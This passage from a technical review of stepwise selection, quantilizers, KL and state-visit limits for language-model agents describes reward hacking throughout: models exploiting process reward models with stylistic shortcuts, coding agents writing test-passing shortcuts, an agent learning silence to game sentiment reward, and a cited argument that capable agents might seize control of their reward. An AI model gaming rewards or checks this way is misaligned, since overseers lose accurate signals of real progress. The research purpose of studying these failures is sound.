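The gains level off, but average accuracy never falls. Selecting among 256 candidates can add as much as 4.5 nats per step, or about 45 over the roughly ten steps of a Qwen2.5-Math solution. The real figure may be much lower, since many candidates for a step of algebra are equivalent. Still, the results show that a lot of repeated selection need not reduce accuracy when the scorer suits the task.

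Geuter and colleagues developed this setup to test guided speculative inference, in which a small model drafts the steps to save time. The decoder adds β · log(p_large/p_small) to each draft's score to correct for the draft coming from the small model instead of the large one. If the chosen draft's adjusted score is below 0.5, the large model writes n candidates of its own. With 16 candidates, the 1.5B and 7B models together scored 60.0%, between the 57.8% and 62.1% they scored separately.

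They prove that, without the fallback, this procedure approaches the large model's tilt at each step as n grows. In their worked example, 201 candidates guarantee a KL divergence of at most 0.1 nats when β = 1. At the β used in the experiments, the same formula requires about 7 × 10¹⁸ candidates. They note that the bound may not be tight, but it does not guarantee that 256 candidates reproduce the tilt.

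### How far a process reward model can be pushed

Snell and colleagues first tried a scorer trained on PRM800K, a public dataset of GPT-4 solutions with human labels for each step. Even best-of-n easily exploited it, probably because PaLM 2's solutions looked different from GPT-4's, so they trained a new scorer on completions from PaLM 2. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) likewise warns that process reward models trained on another model's output often give inaccurate scores, and recommends choosing a search method to suit the scorer.

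Reinforcement learning can put much more optimization pressure on a scorer than choosing among sampled steps does. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained models on AIME problems, using process reward models to supply the reward. The reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and 43% of the gain in reward came from stylistic shortcuts. Changes in style alone hardly affected the scores, but the scorers often failed to detect corrupted logic. This is evidence that the reward can become nearly perfect without the answers becoming correct, but not that accuracy fell.

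Scorer error therefore has the broadest support as a cause of failure, and the bracket and coverage experiments also show loss of variety. It is harder to say how much damage comes from accumulation itself. Measuring that would require changing the number of selections while holding the scorer and the actual KL divergence fixed. The closest experiment, Mudgal and colleagues' block-length test, used an upper bound on the KL divergence rather than the actual value.

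## Which limits on optimization hold over many steps

Better scorers are one protection against over-optimization. Another is to limit how far a system can move from its base model, so that a wrong score can do only limited harm. A limit that works for one choice can fail over a series of them, because the density ratios of the individual choices multiply.

### The quantilizer bound

In 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. According to *New paper*, MIRI's summary of her work, picking from the top tenth causes at most ten times the expected harm of sampling from the base distribution.

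The proof takes two lines. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, and let c(a) be the harm the action does, which the reward may overlook. Selecting a top fraction makes no action more than 1/q times as likely, so Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action. If harm is never negative,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a) · c(a) = E_p[c] / q.

The reward does not appear in this argument, so the bound holds however wrong the ranking is.

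The guarantee fails for any agent that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, because all the harm might lie in that action. Among the distributions that respect this cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected reward, because it raises the probability of the best actions to the cap first. With normally distributed rewards, a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for best-of-10, which has the same cap.

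A quantilizer's guarantee depends on harm never being negative. Suppose half of the base actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10, so the base distribution averages zero. If the proxy reward ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 averages a harm of 10. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If the harms have a limit but the benefits do not, either pure imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than any quantilizer in between.

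### Harms that add up and harms that combine

An agent can also quantilize each of T decisions. If the decisions are independent, so that none affects the options or harms in another, and the total harm is the sum of the separate harms, then the bound applies to each term. The expected total harm is therefore still at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution. For example, if each of 100 decisions has an expected harm of 0.01 under the base distribution, the expected total is 1 under that distribution and at most 10 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

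The result is different when harm requires a combination of steps. Suppose a trader sells a large block of shares with probability 0.1 in each of ten hours. One sale does no damage, but ten in a row crash the market. Under the base distribution, this happens with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the proxy reward always ranks selling highest, the top tenth of options in every hour consists only of selling, so a top-tenth quantilizer sells ten times and the crash is certain. Making each sale ten times as likely therefore makes the crash 10¹⁰ times as likely, which is exactly (1/q)^T with q = 0.1 and T = 10.

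The next table shows how the probability of a crash depends on the number of sales needed to cause it.

| Sales needed | Base distribution | Top half every hour | Top tenth every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0016 | 0.033 | 1 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | 1 |

A milder quantilizer slows the growth but doesn't stop it. With q = 0.5, ten required sales still multiply the probability by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

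Additive harms can also exceed 1/q times the base distribution's expected harm if the decisions are not independent. An early choice may lead to a situation the base distribution rarely enters, and harm done there adds to the expected total in proportion to how often the quantilizer reaches it. The general bound on expected harm at step t is (1/q)^t times the base distribution's expected harm at that step. MIRI notes that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, so this limitation has been part of the proposal from the start.

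### Selecting whole runs

One remedy is to treat a complete run or policy as the action and quantilize only once. The 1/q bound then applies to any harm the run can do, including harm from combinations of steps. In the trading example, the probability of a crash rises from one in ten billion to at most one in a billion.

Runs good enough for a hard task may be very rare. If the base distribution succeeds with probability s, a quantilizer succeeds with probability at most s/q. To succeed almost every time, it needs a q no larger than s, and the bound on harm grows to 1/s times the harm expected under the base distribution. Suppose the base distribution succeeds once in a million runs and causes a disaster once in a billion. A quantilizer with q at one in a million can then succeed every time, with a guarantee that disaster is no likelier than one in a thousand. If disaster is as common as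 success under the base distribution, the bound on its probability is 1, which gives no protection. This problem affects the tasks for which people most want help, such as curing cancer, where a successful research programme is much rarer than one in a hundred ordinary human efforts.

If a developer instead spreads a total ratio of 10 evenly over 100 steps, each step's ratio can be at most 10^(1/100), or about 1.023. The agent then discards only the worst 2.3% of its options at each step. The next table compares this with stronger selection, assuming the same 100 independent, normally distributed step rewards as the earlier best-of-4 example.

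| Selection | Largest density ratio of a run | Gain in standard deviations of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth of whole runs | 10 | 1.8 |
| Top 97.7% of options at each step | 10 | 0.55 |
| Top tenth of options at each step | 10¹⁰⁰ | 17.5 |

The first two methods both keep one tenth of the base distribution's runs. Whole-run selection keeps the tenth with the highest totals, while the mild stepwise selector keeps the runs with no very bad step, so whole-run selection gains three times as much at the same worst-case ratio.

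An agent can also optimize some steps more than others under a limit on the whole run. Suppose a program multiplies the density ratios as the run proceeds and keeps the product from exceeding 10, so that no run can become more than ten times as likely as under the base policy. The agent could then choose from the best tenth of its options once, or from the better half three times, so it would have to save this selection for the decisions that matter most.

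Choosing each of 100 actions from the top 1% is therefore very different from choosing a whole run from the top 1%. One base run in a hundred is in the top 1% of runs, but only one in 10²⁰⁰ consists entirely of actions from the top 1%. A chain of such actions soon leads to situations for which the base distribution provides no evidence of safety. Limiting optimization at each action may still help, because it prevents the agent from relying on any single action that is very rare under the base distribution, but it does not provide a useful quantilizer guarantee for the whole run.

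Carey tested selection over whole playthroughs in three games with deliberately misleading rewards. People had recorded between 380 and 3,835 playthroughs of each game. The quantilizer ranked complete playthroughs by the misleading reward, and a neural network learned to imitate the highest-ranked ones.

In Mountain Car, where a car has to reach a finish line, agents were rewarded for being far to the right. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, they were rewarded for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, they were rewarded for the game's score, which a player can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The agents trained to maximize these rewards exploited them, and the quantilizers did better on the true goal in all three games.

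Quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer did substantially better than imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, because the hidden effect there could only be harmful. The networks only approximated the quantilizer's distribution, so the results are better evidence about the practical method than about the bound.

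### Limiting how often an agent reaches each state

A third kind of limit, between limits on single actions and limits on whole runs, restricts how often an agent gets into each situation, which reinforcement learning calls a state. Let d_π(s) be the share of time that an agent following policy π spends in state s, with later times counting for less, and let d_p(s) be the same share for the base policy.

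Suppose each state carries an unknown penalty that is never negative and averages at most 1 under the base policy. The worst case for the agent is that the entire penalty sits in the state whose share has grown the most. That penalty can be as large as 1/d_p(s), so its expected value for the agent is d_π(s)/d_p(s). The best guarantee then comes from choosing the policy that maximizes

E_dπ[r] − η · exp(D_∞(d_π ‖ d_p)),

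where η sets how heavily the penalty counts. D_∞ is the Rényi divergence of order infinity, which is the logarithm of the largest density ratio between two distributions. Exponentiating it gives back the ratio itself, so the agent pays η times the largest factor by which it increases its visits to any state.

A policy that solves this problem is called quantilal. In general, it does not correspond to sampling from a top fraction, because the environment determines which combinations of visits are possible. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may need to choose actions at random. With geometric discounting, where each step counts a fixed fraction less than the one before, it needs only the current state to choose an action. If the agent knows the probabilities of moving between states, linear programming can find a quantilal policy in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

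The guarantee assumes that penalties add over states, so it depends on what a state records. If the trader's state shows only whether a sale is happening, a top-tenth quantilizer acting every hour visits the selling state ten times as often as the base policy and stays within a limit of 10. If the state also counts earlier sales, the same strategy reaches the state "ten sales" 10¹⁰ times as often, which exceeds the limit. Counting sales adds only a few states, but when harm could depend on any detail of the past, the state has to contain the full history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states then takes exponential time.

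### Why small changes in action can add up

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies a limit on state visits to reinforcement learning with a flawed reward. One test environment simulates patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures health, while the proxy puts more weight on saving money on insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in every action, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

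A simpler case, adapted from one of their proofs, shows why action limits miss this. Suppose an agent can move permanently from a good state to a bad one. The base policy makes the move with probability 1% at each step and spends half its discounted time in each state over a horizon of about 100 steps. A new policy that makes the move with probability 2% differs by only 0.004 nats per step, but it spends 67% of its discounted time in the bad state. If the horizon is ten times as long and both probabilities are a tenth as large, the divergence per step falls to 0.0004 nats, but the bad state's share is still 67%.

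Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost any penalty on the average divergence between action choices has this weakness. For each such penalty, some environment has a policy that increases the penalized proxy reward while doing worse than the base policy on the true reward. Averaging matters because the example's total KL divergence over the horizon is about 0.13 nats in both versions, so a penalty on the total would not shrink as runs get longer. By the chain rule, the total KL divergence also limits how much state visits can change.

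For visits, they prove a positive result. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of ρ under the base policy, and measure improvements over that policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the agent's visits and the base policy's, where a visit is a state together with the action taken there. It equals the density ratio of the agent's visits to the base policy's, averaged over the agent's visits, minus one. The limit comes from the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward. This part has a variance of 1 − ρ² under the base policy, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality an agent can raise that part's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ².

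For a single choice from the top fraction q, χ² = 1/q − 1. With a normally distributed proxy and a correlation of 0.9, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40 standard deviations when choosing from the top half and 0.50 when choosing from the top tenth. For the top hundredth, the bound is negative, so it guarantees no gain. The true gain might still be large, but only if the proxy's errors happen to be harmless.

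Even with a good proxy, the bound may never become positive. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy makes the bound positive. An agent that maximizes the bound will then stay at the base policy, which avoids harm but misses the improvement.

### Experiments with limits on state visits

When an environment has too many states to list, Laidlaw and colleagues train a neural network to distinguish the agent's visits from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the density ratio. They subtract a penalty based on this estimate from the proxy reward. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs in four environments, where higher is better. "Visits" counts states together with the actions taken in them.

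| Limit on | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| *Base policy, no training* | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Visits, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Visits, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

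Without a limit, every agent did far worse than the base policy. In the traffic simulator, for example, agents raised the average speed by blocking on-ramps, which left other cars waiting. Limits on visits worked better than limits on actions in all four environments. The gap was largest for glucose, where limiting actions did not improve on the base policy and limiting visits came close to training on the true reward (−43.4).

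Two details weaken the comparison. First, each number uses the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a developer could not normally measure, although χ² limits on visits also worked over a wider range of strengths. Second, another variant, which counted states but ignored actions, was less reliable. In traffic control, its χ² version scored −2.18, worse than either limit on actions.

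For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the distinction between limiting visits and limiting actions largely disappears. Laidlaw and colleagues show that KL limits on the two, summed over tokens, are equivalent when the state is the text so far, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. The limits differ for an agent whose environment responds unpredictably or can reach the same state by different routes. In their language-model test, replacing KL with χ² raised the median true reward from 16.81 to 16.94, a gain smaller than the spread between the KL runs. The base policy scored 16.37. The later *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps their definition of a correlated proxy and develops a robust-optimization approach from it.

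A limit on actions can still control visits if it is strict enough for the length of the run. In *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers study teams of language models that take turns adding messages to a shared text. They prove that if an update changes the active model's messages by at most δ nats on average, the average of any quantity between −1 and 1 changes by at most

√2 · γ/(1 − γ) · √δ

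over the states visited, where γ is the discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the horizon. With a horizon of 100 steps, keeping the change below 0.1 requires a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats. The chain rule gives a tighter bound that grows with the square root of the horizon, and by that bound 5 × 10⁻⁵ nats is enough. Both are much stricter than a limit that looks mild for one step.

Xie and colleagues also show that their guarantee depends on which runs a developer uses to check the limit. If developers update the models one after another but reuse runs recorded at the start, each model trains on situations that earlier updates have already changed. The resulting penalty in the guarantee grows with the square of the number of models, but it grows only linearly if developers collect fresh runs after every update. Their method collects fresh runs each time and scored 7.1% higher on average than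 the baselines.

### When the base model only imitates a trusted person

All these limits compare an agent with a base model, so they are only as safe as that model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues consider a case close to current practice, in which a KL limit keeps the agent near a base model that has learned to imitate people. They argue that even a KL limit on the whole run can permit behaviour that those people would never show.

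Part of the problem is that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator is uncertain and gives it a probability of 1%. KL(people‖imitator), the direction that training measures, is then only 0.01 nats. An agent that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator, which a typical limit would allow, but an infinite divergence from the people.

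A KL limit restrains rare behaviour much less than a quantilizer does. At 2.30 nats from the base model, a top-tenth quantilizer over whole runs raises the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most one in 100,000, while another agent at the same distance can raise it to 20%. But the quantilizer's bound is also relative to the imitator, so it still permits some behaviour that people would never show.

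Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Any explanation that fits the data so far has a modified version in which people act as before until some unprecedented event, then start to pursue a very high reward. The modified version fits the data equally well. If it needs Δ more bits of code, the imitator gives it about 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

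After the event, an agent can therefore follow the reward-seeking policy while diverging from the imitator by at most about Δ · log 2 nats. If Δ were 30 bits, this would be 21 nats for the rest of the run, however long it lasts. Almost all of this divergence occurs when the agent switches, because afterwards the imitator assigns high probability to the new behaviour continuing.

More training data helps very little. The event has to be new, so with more experience the agent must wait for a more complicated one. But the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The theorem matters for safety if policies with nearly maximal reward are harmful and the agent can find them. Cohen and colleagues consider this plausible for very capable agents, which might get the most reward by taking control of how it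 is assigned.

They looked for the same pattern in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, which wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. A reinforcement learning agent adjusted the teacher's tokens and was rewarded for positive sentiment in each student reply. The network's design capped total KL at 10 or 20 nats per episode, which ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

With a KL allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward, and short turns left room for more replies. The agent used much of its allowance on the first few silences, after which Mixtral continued the pattern with little further steering. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly its whole allowance on the same strategy but had only moderate success.

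In pairwise comparisons of the teachers, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of cases and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation but kept the total KL limit fixed, the share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although the KL divergence per token was lower. The average divergence per token can therefore be low even when the agent's behaviour has changed permanently, because the divergence that produces the change can occur early on.

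A limit of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the base model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers repeatedly answers a student with silence, so the agent is probably further from people than from Mixtral. The experiment supports the claim that a KL limit lets an agent switch to simple behaviour with only a small increase in KL divergence. It does not show that the strategies with the highest reward are generally simple, which the theorem requires, and the only harm was a bad conversation. The reward also favoured short turns, which made silence unusually attractive.

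Replacing KL with total variation distance would be worse. With a limit of 0.1, an agent can move a tenth of its probability to the highest-reward behaviour even if the base model never does it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even when the base model perfectly imitates a trusted person.

They propose changing the imitator instead. A "pessimistic" imitator considers several plausible explanations of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three explanations give an action 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%, and no agent with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take it. The action probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help.

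If the true explanation is among those considered, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. The agent should need help less and less often, because the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking stays finite however long it runs. But the exact method is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They mention using several trained models as the plausible explanations, but are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

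## Tilting an agent's actions in an environment

An agent's run contains text the agent did not write, such as search results, error messages and other people's replies. When a language model answers a single prompt, a whole-response tilt reweights only the model's own choices. A tilt over trajectories also reweights the environment's replies, which the agent does not control.

### Actions and replies

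Let s_t be the full record before step t, a_t the agent's action and o_t the environment's reply. The probability of a trajectory τ is a product over steps:

p(τ) = Π p(a_t | s_t) · env(o_t | s_t, a_t)

The tilt multiplies this by exp(r(τ)/β) and rescales. The same calculation as for tokens then gives one rule for actions and another for replies:

p_β(a | s) = p(a | s) · V(s, a) / V(s)

env_β(o | s, a) = env(o | s, a) · V(s, a, o) / V(s, a)

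V(s, a) is the average tilt weight of runs that take action a after s, and V(s, a, o) is the average for those that then receive reply o. The second rule makes favorable replies more likely than they really are. An agent can follow the first rule, but the replies will still have their real probabilities.

Suppose β = 1 and the base model is equally likely to choose either of two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so its expected reward is 0.4. Tilting trajectories gives the safe action a weight of e, or 2.72, and the risky action a weight of 0.1 · e⁴ + 0.9 = 6.36, so the risky action's probability is 6.36/9.08 = 0.70. Tilting actions by their expected reward gives the risky action a weight of only e^0.4 = 1.49 and a probability of 0.35.

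| | Base model | Trajectory tilt | Tilt by expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the risky action | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Chance that it pays, under the distribution | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Average reward under the distribution | 0.70 | 2.71 | 0.79 |
| Average reward when the agent really acts | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

An agent that takes its action probabilities from the trajectory tilt does worse than the base model. The tilted distribution has an average reward of 2.71, but most of that comes from raising the chance of the payoff from 10% to 86%, which the agent can't do through its actions.

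Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes this as risk-seeking behaviour. One very good outcome can dominate an average of exponentials even when the likelier outcomes are terrible. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward of 10 is worth 0.01 on average, yet at β = 1 an agent following the trajectory tilt would choose it over the safe action 89% of the time.

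### Holding the environment fixed

The derivation of the tilt assumed that any distribution over outputs was available. Levine's correction is to optimize only over distributions that keep the environment's real probabilities. The environment factors then cancel in the KL divergence, which leaves one term for each action. With U(s′) for the value of the record after the reply, the two approaches differ in a single term:

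Trajectory tilt: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · log E[exp(U(s′)/β)]

Fixed environment: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[U(s′)]

Both then choose actions in proportion to p(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β). The two lines are the same if every action has only one possible outcome, as in ordinary text generation, where adding a given token to a text always has the same result.

The trajectory tilt and the corrected tilt also nearly agree when the tilt is mild. The trajectory tilt adds a bonus to the expected reward of roughly the reward's variance divided by 2β, which vanishes as β grows. At β = 4, the risky action has a probability of 0.48 under the trajectory tilt and 0.46 under the corrected one. Below a β of about 2, the trajectory tilt gives the risky action the higher probability.

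A preference for gambles is less of a problem when rewards are only pass or fail. If a pass is worth 1, a fail is worth 0, and P is the chance of passing after an action, the action's weight is 1 + P · (exp(1/β) − 1), which always rises with P. Most agent benchmarks score runs as pass or fail, so they would seldom reveal a preference for gambles.

Training on selected runs can introduce the same error. If a developer trains the agent to imitate only the runs with a reward of 4, the agent will always take the risky action. If the developer keeps every run with a reward of at least 1, the agent will take it only 9% of the time. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes such failures to a mismatch between the criterion for success and the real objective. ESPER, the method in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), instead trains agents on a learned estimate of the expected return,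 and their actual performance is then often close to the target they were given.

### Copying, restarting and acting once

Selecting among runs can benefit from luck if the selected run's result stands. Suppose a developer runs the base model 20 times in separate copies of the environment and keeps the best result. At least one run gets the payoff of 4 with probability 0.64, and the average reward is 2.92. But if the 20 runs take place in a simulator and the agent then repeats the winning action in the real world, a new random draw determines the outcome. The agent then takes the risky action 64% of the time and averages 0.62, which is less than the base model's 0.70.

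Planners that use sequential Monte Carlo can favour actions that did well in simulation only by luck. In *NeSyFS* (2026), the planner resamples simulated runs by their progress, picks one of the survivors at random and takes only its first action in the real environment. *SPO* (2024) uses a similar planner but was tested only in deterministic settings. The paper warns that in random settings, the weights could favour lucky dynamics and encourage risk-seeking.

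What an agent can do at all depends on whether a developer can copy or restart its environment.

| Environment | Select an action before taking it | Best-of-n over runs | Resample or back up during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyable at any point, such as a simulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restartable only from the beginning, such as many software containers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Available once, such as a user's live computer | Yes | No | No |

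*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies sequential Monte Carlo to agents. The method only works in the first setting, because copying a run means copying its environment as well as its text.

*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) explains why containers often belong in the second row. Tools for saving a running container cannot reliably preserve shared memory or the links between background processes. Replaying the earlier actions in a fresh container is slow and may lead to a different state, because process timing and interactions with outside systems vary.

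Even a restart may be impossible outside a test environment. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, note that parallel runs on a live desktop can interfere with each other. Separate virtual machines don't fully prevent this if the runs share an email account, cloud storage or a shopping cart. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, make the same point about agents that work directly on a user's machine, where only one copy of the environment exists.

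An agent that is about to send an email or delete a file can therefore select only among proposed actions. It has to judge them by their predicted consequences, and if it misjudges, the mistake takes effect immediately.

### Selecting actions or runs in practice

*Agent-Editing World Model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing among three actions at every turn with choosing among up to three complete runs, using the same agents and the same stronger model as judge. The next table shows its averages over six benchmarks beside the other groups' results. All scores are percentages, with the number of candidates in brackets where reported.

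| Study and agent | One run | Select each action | Select among runs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | 28.5 | 35.1 (3) | 33.7 (3) | – |
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | 34.5 | 38.9 (3) | 38.9 (3) | – |
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B | 42.2 | 45.4 (3) | 45.6 (3) | – |
| Zainullina and colleagues, tuned Qwen2.5-72B | 22.8 | 32.4 | 37.6 (10) | 44.1 |
| Zainullina and colleagues, GPT-4o | 22.0 | 29.2 | 34.0 (5) | 40.0 |
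| Bhandari and colleagues, K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3 | 77.9 (4) | – | – |
| Bhandari and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5 | 55.2 (8) | – | – |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini | 49.8 | – | 60.2 (10) | – |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, GPT-5 | 62.6 | – | 69.9 (10) | – |

Rows from different groups use different tasks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Sun and colleagues' averages are almost equal, but which method did better depended consistently on the type of task. Selecting among runs did better for all three agents on two web-search benchmarks and on repairing existing software. When the agents had to build a software repository from scratch, selecting each action did better in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. A new repository has many parts that can each be right or wrong, which may favour a method that combines good pieces from different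 candidates. A search that starts from a wrong idea may need a fresh run. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues similarly argue that selecting actions keeps an agent on its current plan even when an easier one exists.

Zainullina and colleagues found that the two methods complement each other. With the Qwen agent, selecting each action scored 32.4%, selecting among five runs scored 32.3%, and doing both scored 40.0%. They tested on only 50 software issues, using models from 2025 or earlier.

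Choosing the right run is still difficult. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that the chance of at least one correct run kept rising with more runs, but the agents' ability to pick it out did not keep up. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built a judge that reads short accounts of what each run changed on the computer. On the 159 tasks where some of the ten runs succeeded and others failed, it picked a correct run 78.4% of the time, according to the benchmark's own scripts.

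Bhandari and colleagues asked a stronger model to choose among the agent's proposed actions on 89 terminal tasks, so part of the gain may come from that model's knowledge. The stronger model chose to edit files and run tests more often than a random choice would have, and to read less often. Runs became 40 to 50% shorter but used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens in total.

### How large T is

These experiments give realistic values for T. The unassisted agents in the terminal tasks averaged 65 to 70 turns under an eight-hour limit. Sun and colleagues' largest agent averaged 56 to 83 turns, depending on the benchmark. On desktop tasks, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' agent made about 35 model calls and took 15 minutes on average. T is much larger when counted in tokens, since K2-Horizon's 70 turns contained about 72,000 tokens.

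The terminal agents took about 41 turns with four candidates per turn and about 34 to 37 with eight. The best-of-n formula gives an upper bound on the total divergence of 26 nats with four candidates and at least 41 with eight, compared with 1.2 for choosing once among eight complete runs. The actual divergence is probably much smaller, because many proposals amount to the same action. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) uses this overlap to save computation, spending extra effort on selection only when the candidates disagree.

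The pass rates rose despite all this selection, and Bhandari and colleagues report checking that the gains did not come from cheating. This fits the earlier results with good process reward models, where heavy selection at each step did not lower average accuracy.

### Trying actions in a model of the world

If an agent cannot undo an action, it can first try the action in a simulator or in a learned world model, which predicts how the environment will respond. *R-WoM* (2025) does this for computer use by simulating several steps after each proposed action and choosing the action with the highest estimated reward. In *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026), a robot's model generates four short sequences of movements, each with a predicted future. The robot executes the sequence that scores best, observes the real result and plans again.

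An agent has to average the simulated outcomes of each action before it compares actions. If it simulates the risky action 20 times, there is an 88% chance that at least one try pays off, so an agent that looks at the best outcome will usually gamble. The average of the 20 tries exceeds the safe action's reward only about 1% of the time.

Averaging cannot correct a world model that is wrong. Sun and colleagues point out that search results depend on changing web pages and hidden rankings, and that terminal output depends on the state of the files, so both are hard to predict. A simulated reply may also contain invented evidence. Looking further ahead also takes more computation. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, explains that shallow simulation takes little computation but misses later consequences, while the number of futures in a deep search grows exponentially.

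Agents also have to know when to simulate. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) lets them simulate an action before taking it, such as breaking down a door or crawling into a vent to escape a room. As the title states, current agents fail to use this option well.

### Feedback through the environment

An action changes what the agent sees next, so one selection can affect later steps even after selection stops. Suppose a coding agent takes ten steps, and at each step the base model has a 10% chance of writing a shortcut that passes a visible test without solving the task. After the first shortcut, the passing test stays in the record and raises the chance to 50% at every later step. The selector always ranks shortcuts above other actions. The table gives the expected number of shortcuts in ten steps.

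| Selection | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Best-of-4 at the first step only | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Best-of-4 at every step | 3.4 | 7.7 |

With feedback, the single selection at the first step adds 0.84 shortcuts, but only 0.24 occur at that step. The base model adds the other 0.60 at later steps, without further selection, because it is continuing a different record. A limit on state visits would cover this effect, but a limit applied to each later action separately would not.

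Pan and colleagues described a related failure, in-context reward hacking, in 2024. A model that is repeatedly revising its output in response to feedback starts to exploit flaws in that feedback, even though its weights do not change. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) places the problem in loops where the same model both writes and judges, but faulty feedback from outside can cause it too. *COBALT* (2026) tested models on programming tasks with some incorrect test cases. The models could change only their own code, not the tests, and even the latest ones often adapted the code to the faulty feedback. Training on examples with incorrect tests reduced some of this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

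Larger optimization loops show a similar gap between measured and real progress. An earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, included in *SpecBench* (2026), had agents repeatedly revise code after seeing how it performed. In 73.8% of the runs on GPU code and 46.8% of those on algorithm design, the measured score improved without a gain on the real task. These figures show that the problem is common in such loops, but they don't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of a poor measure.

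Mistakes can also accumulate without any reward. Sun and colleagues found that agents treat guesses as facts or keep outdated plans, and that these errors stay in the record and distort later decisions. Their remedy, EditAct, uses a trained model to judge each proposed action and rewrite the unproductive ones, along with the reasoning behind them, before the agent acts. On terminal tasks, the 35B agent scored 48.3% with both rewritten and 39.7% with only the action rewritten. This suggests that faulty reasoning left in the record does harm even when the agent takes a better action. Rewriting also removes a safeguard of best-of-n, because the new action may be one the base model would almost never propose.

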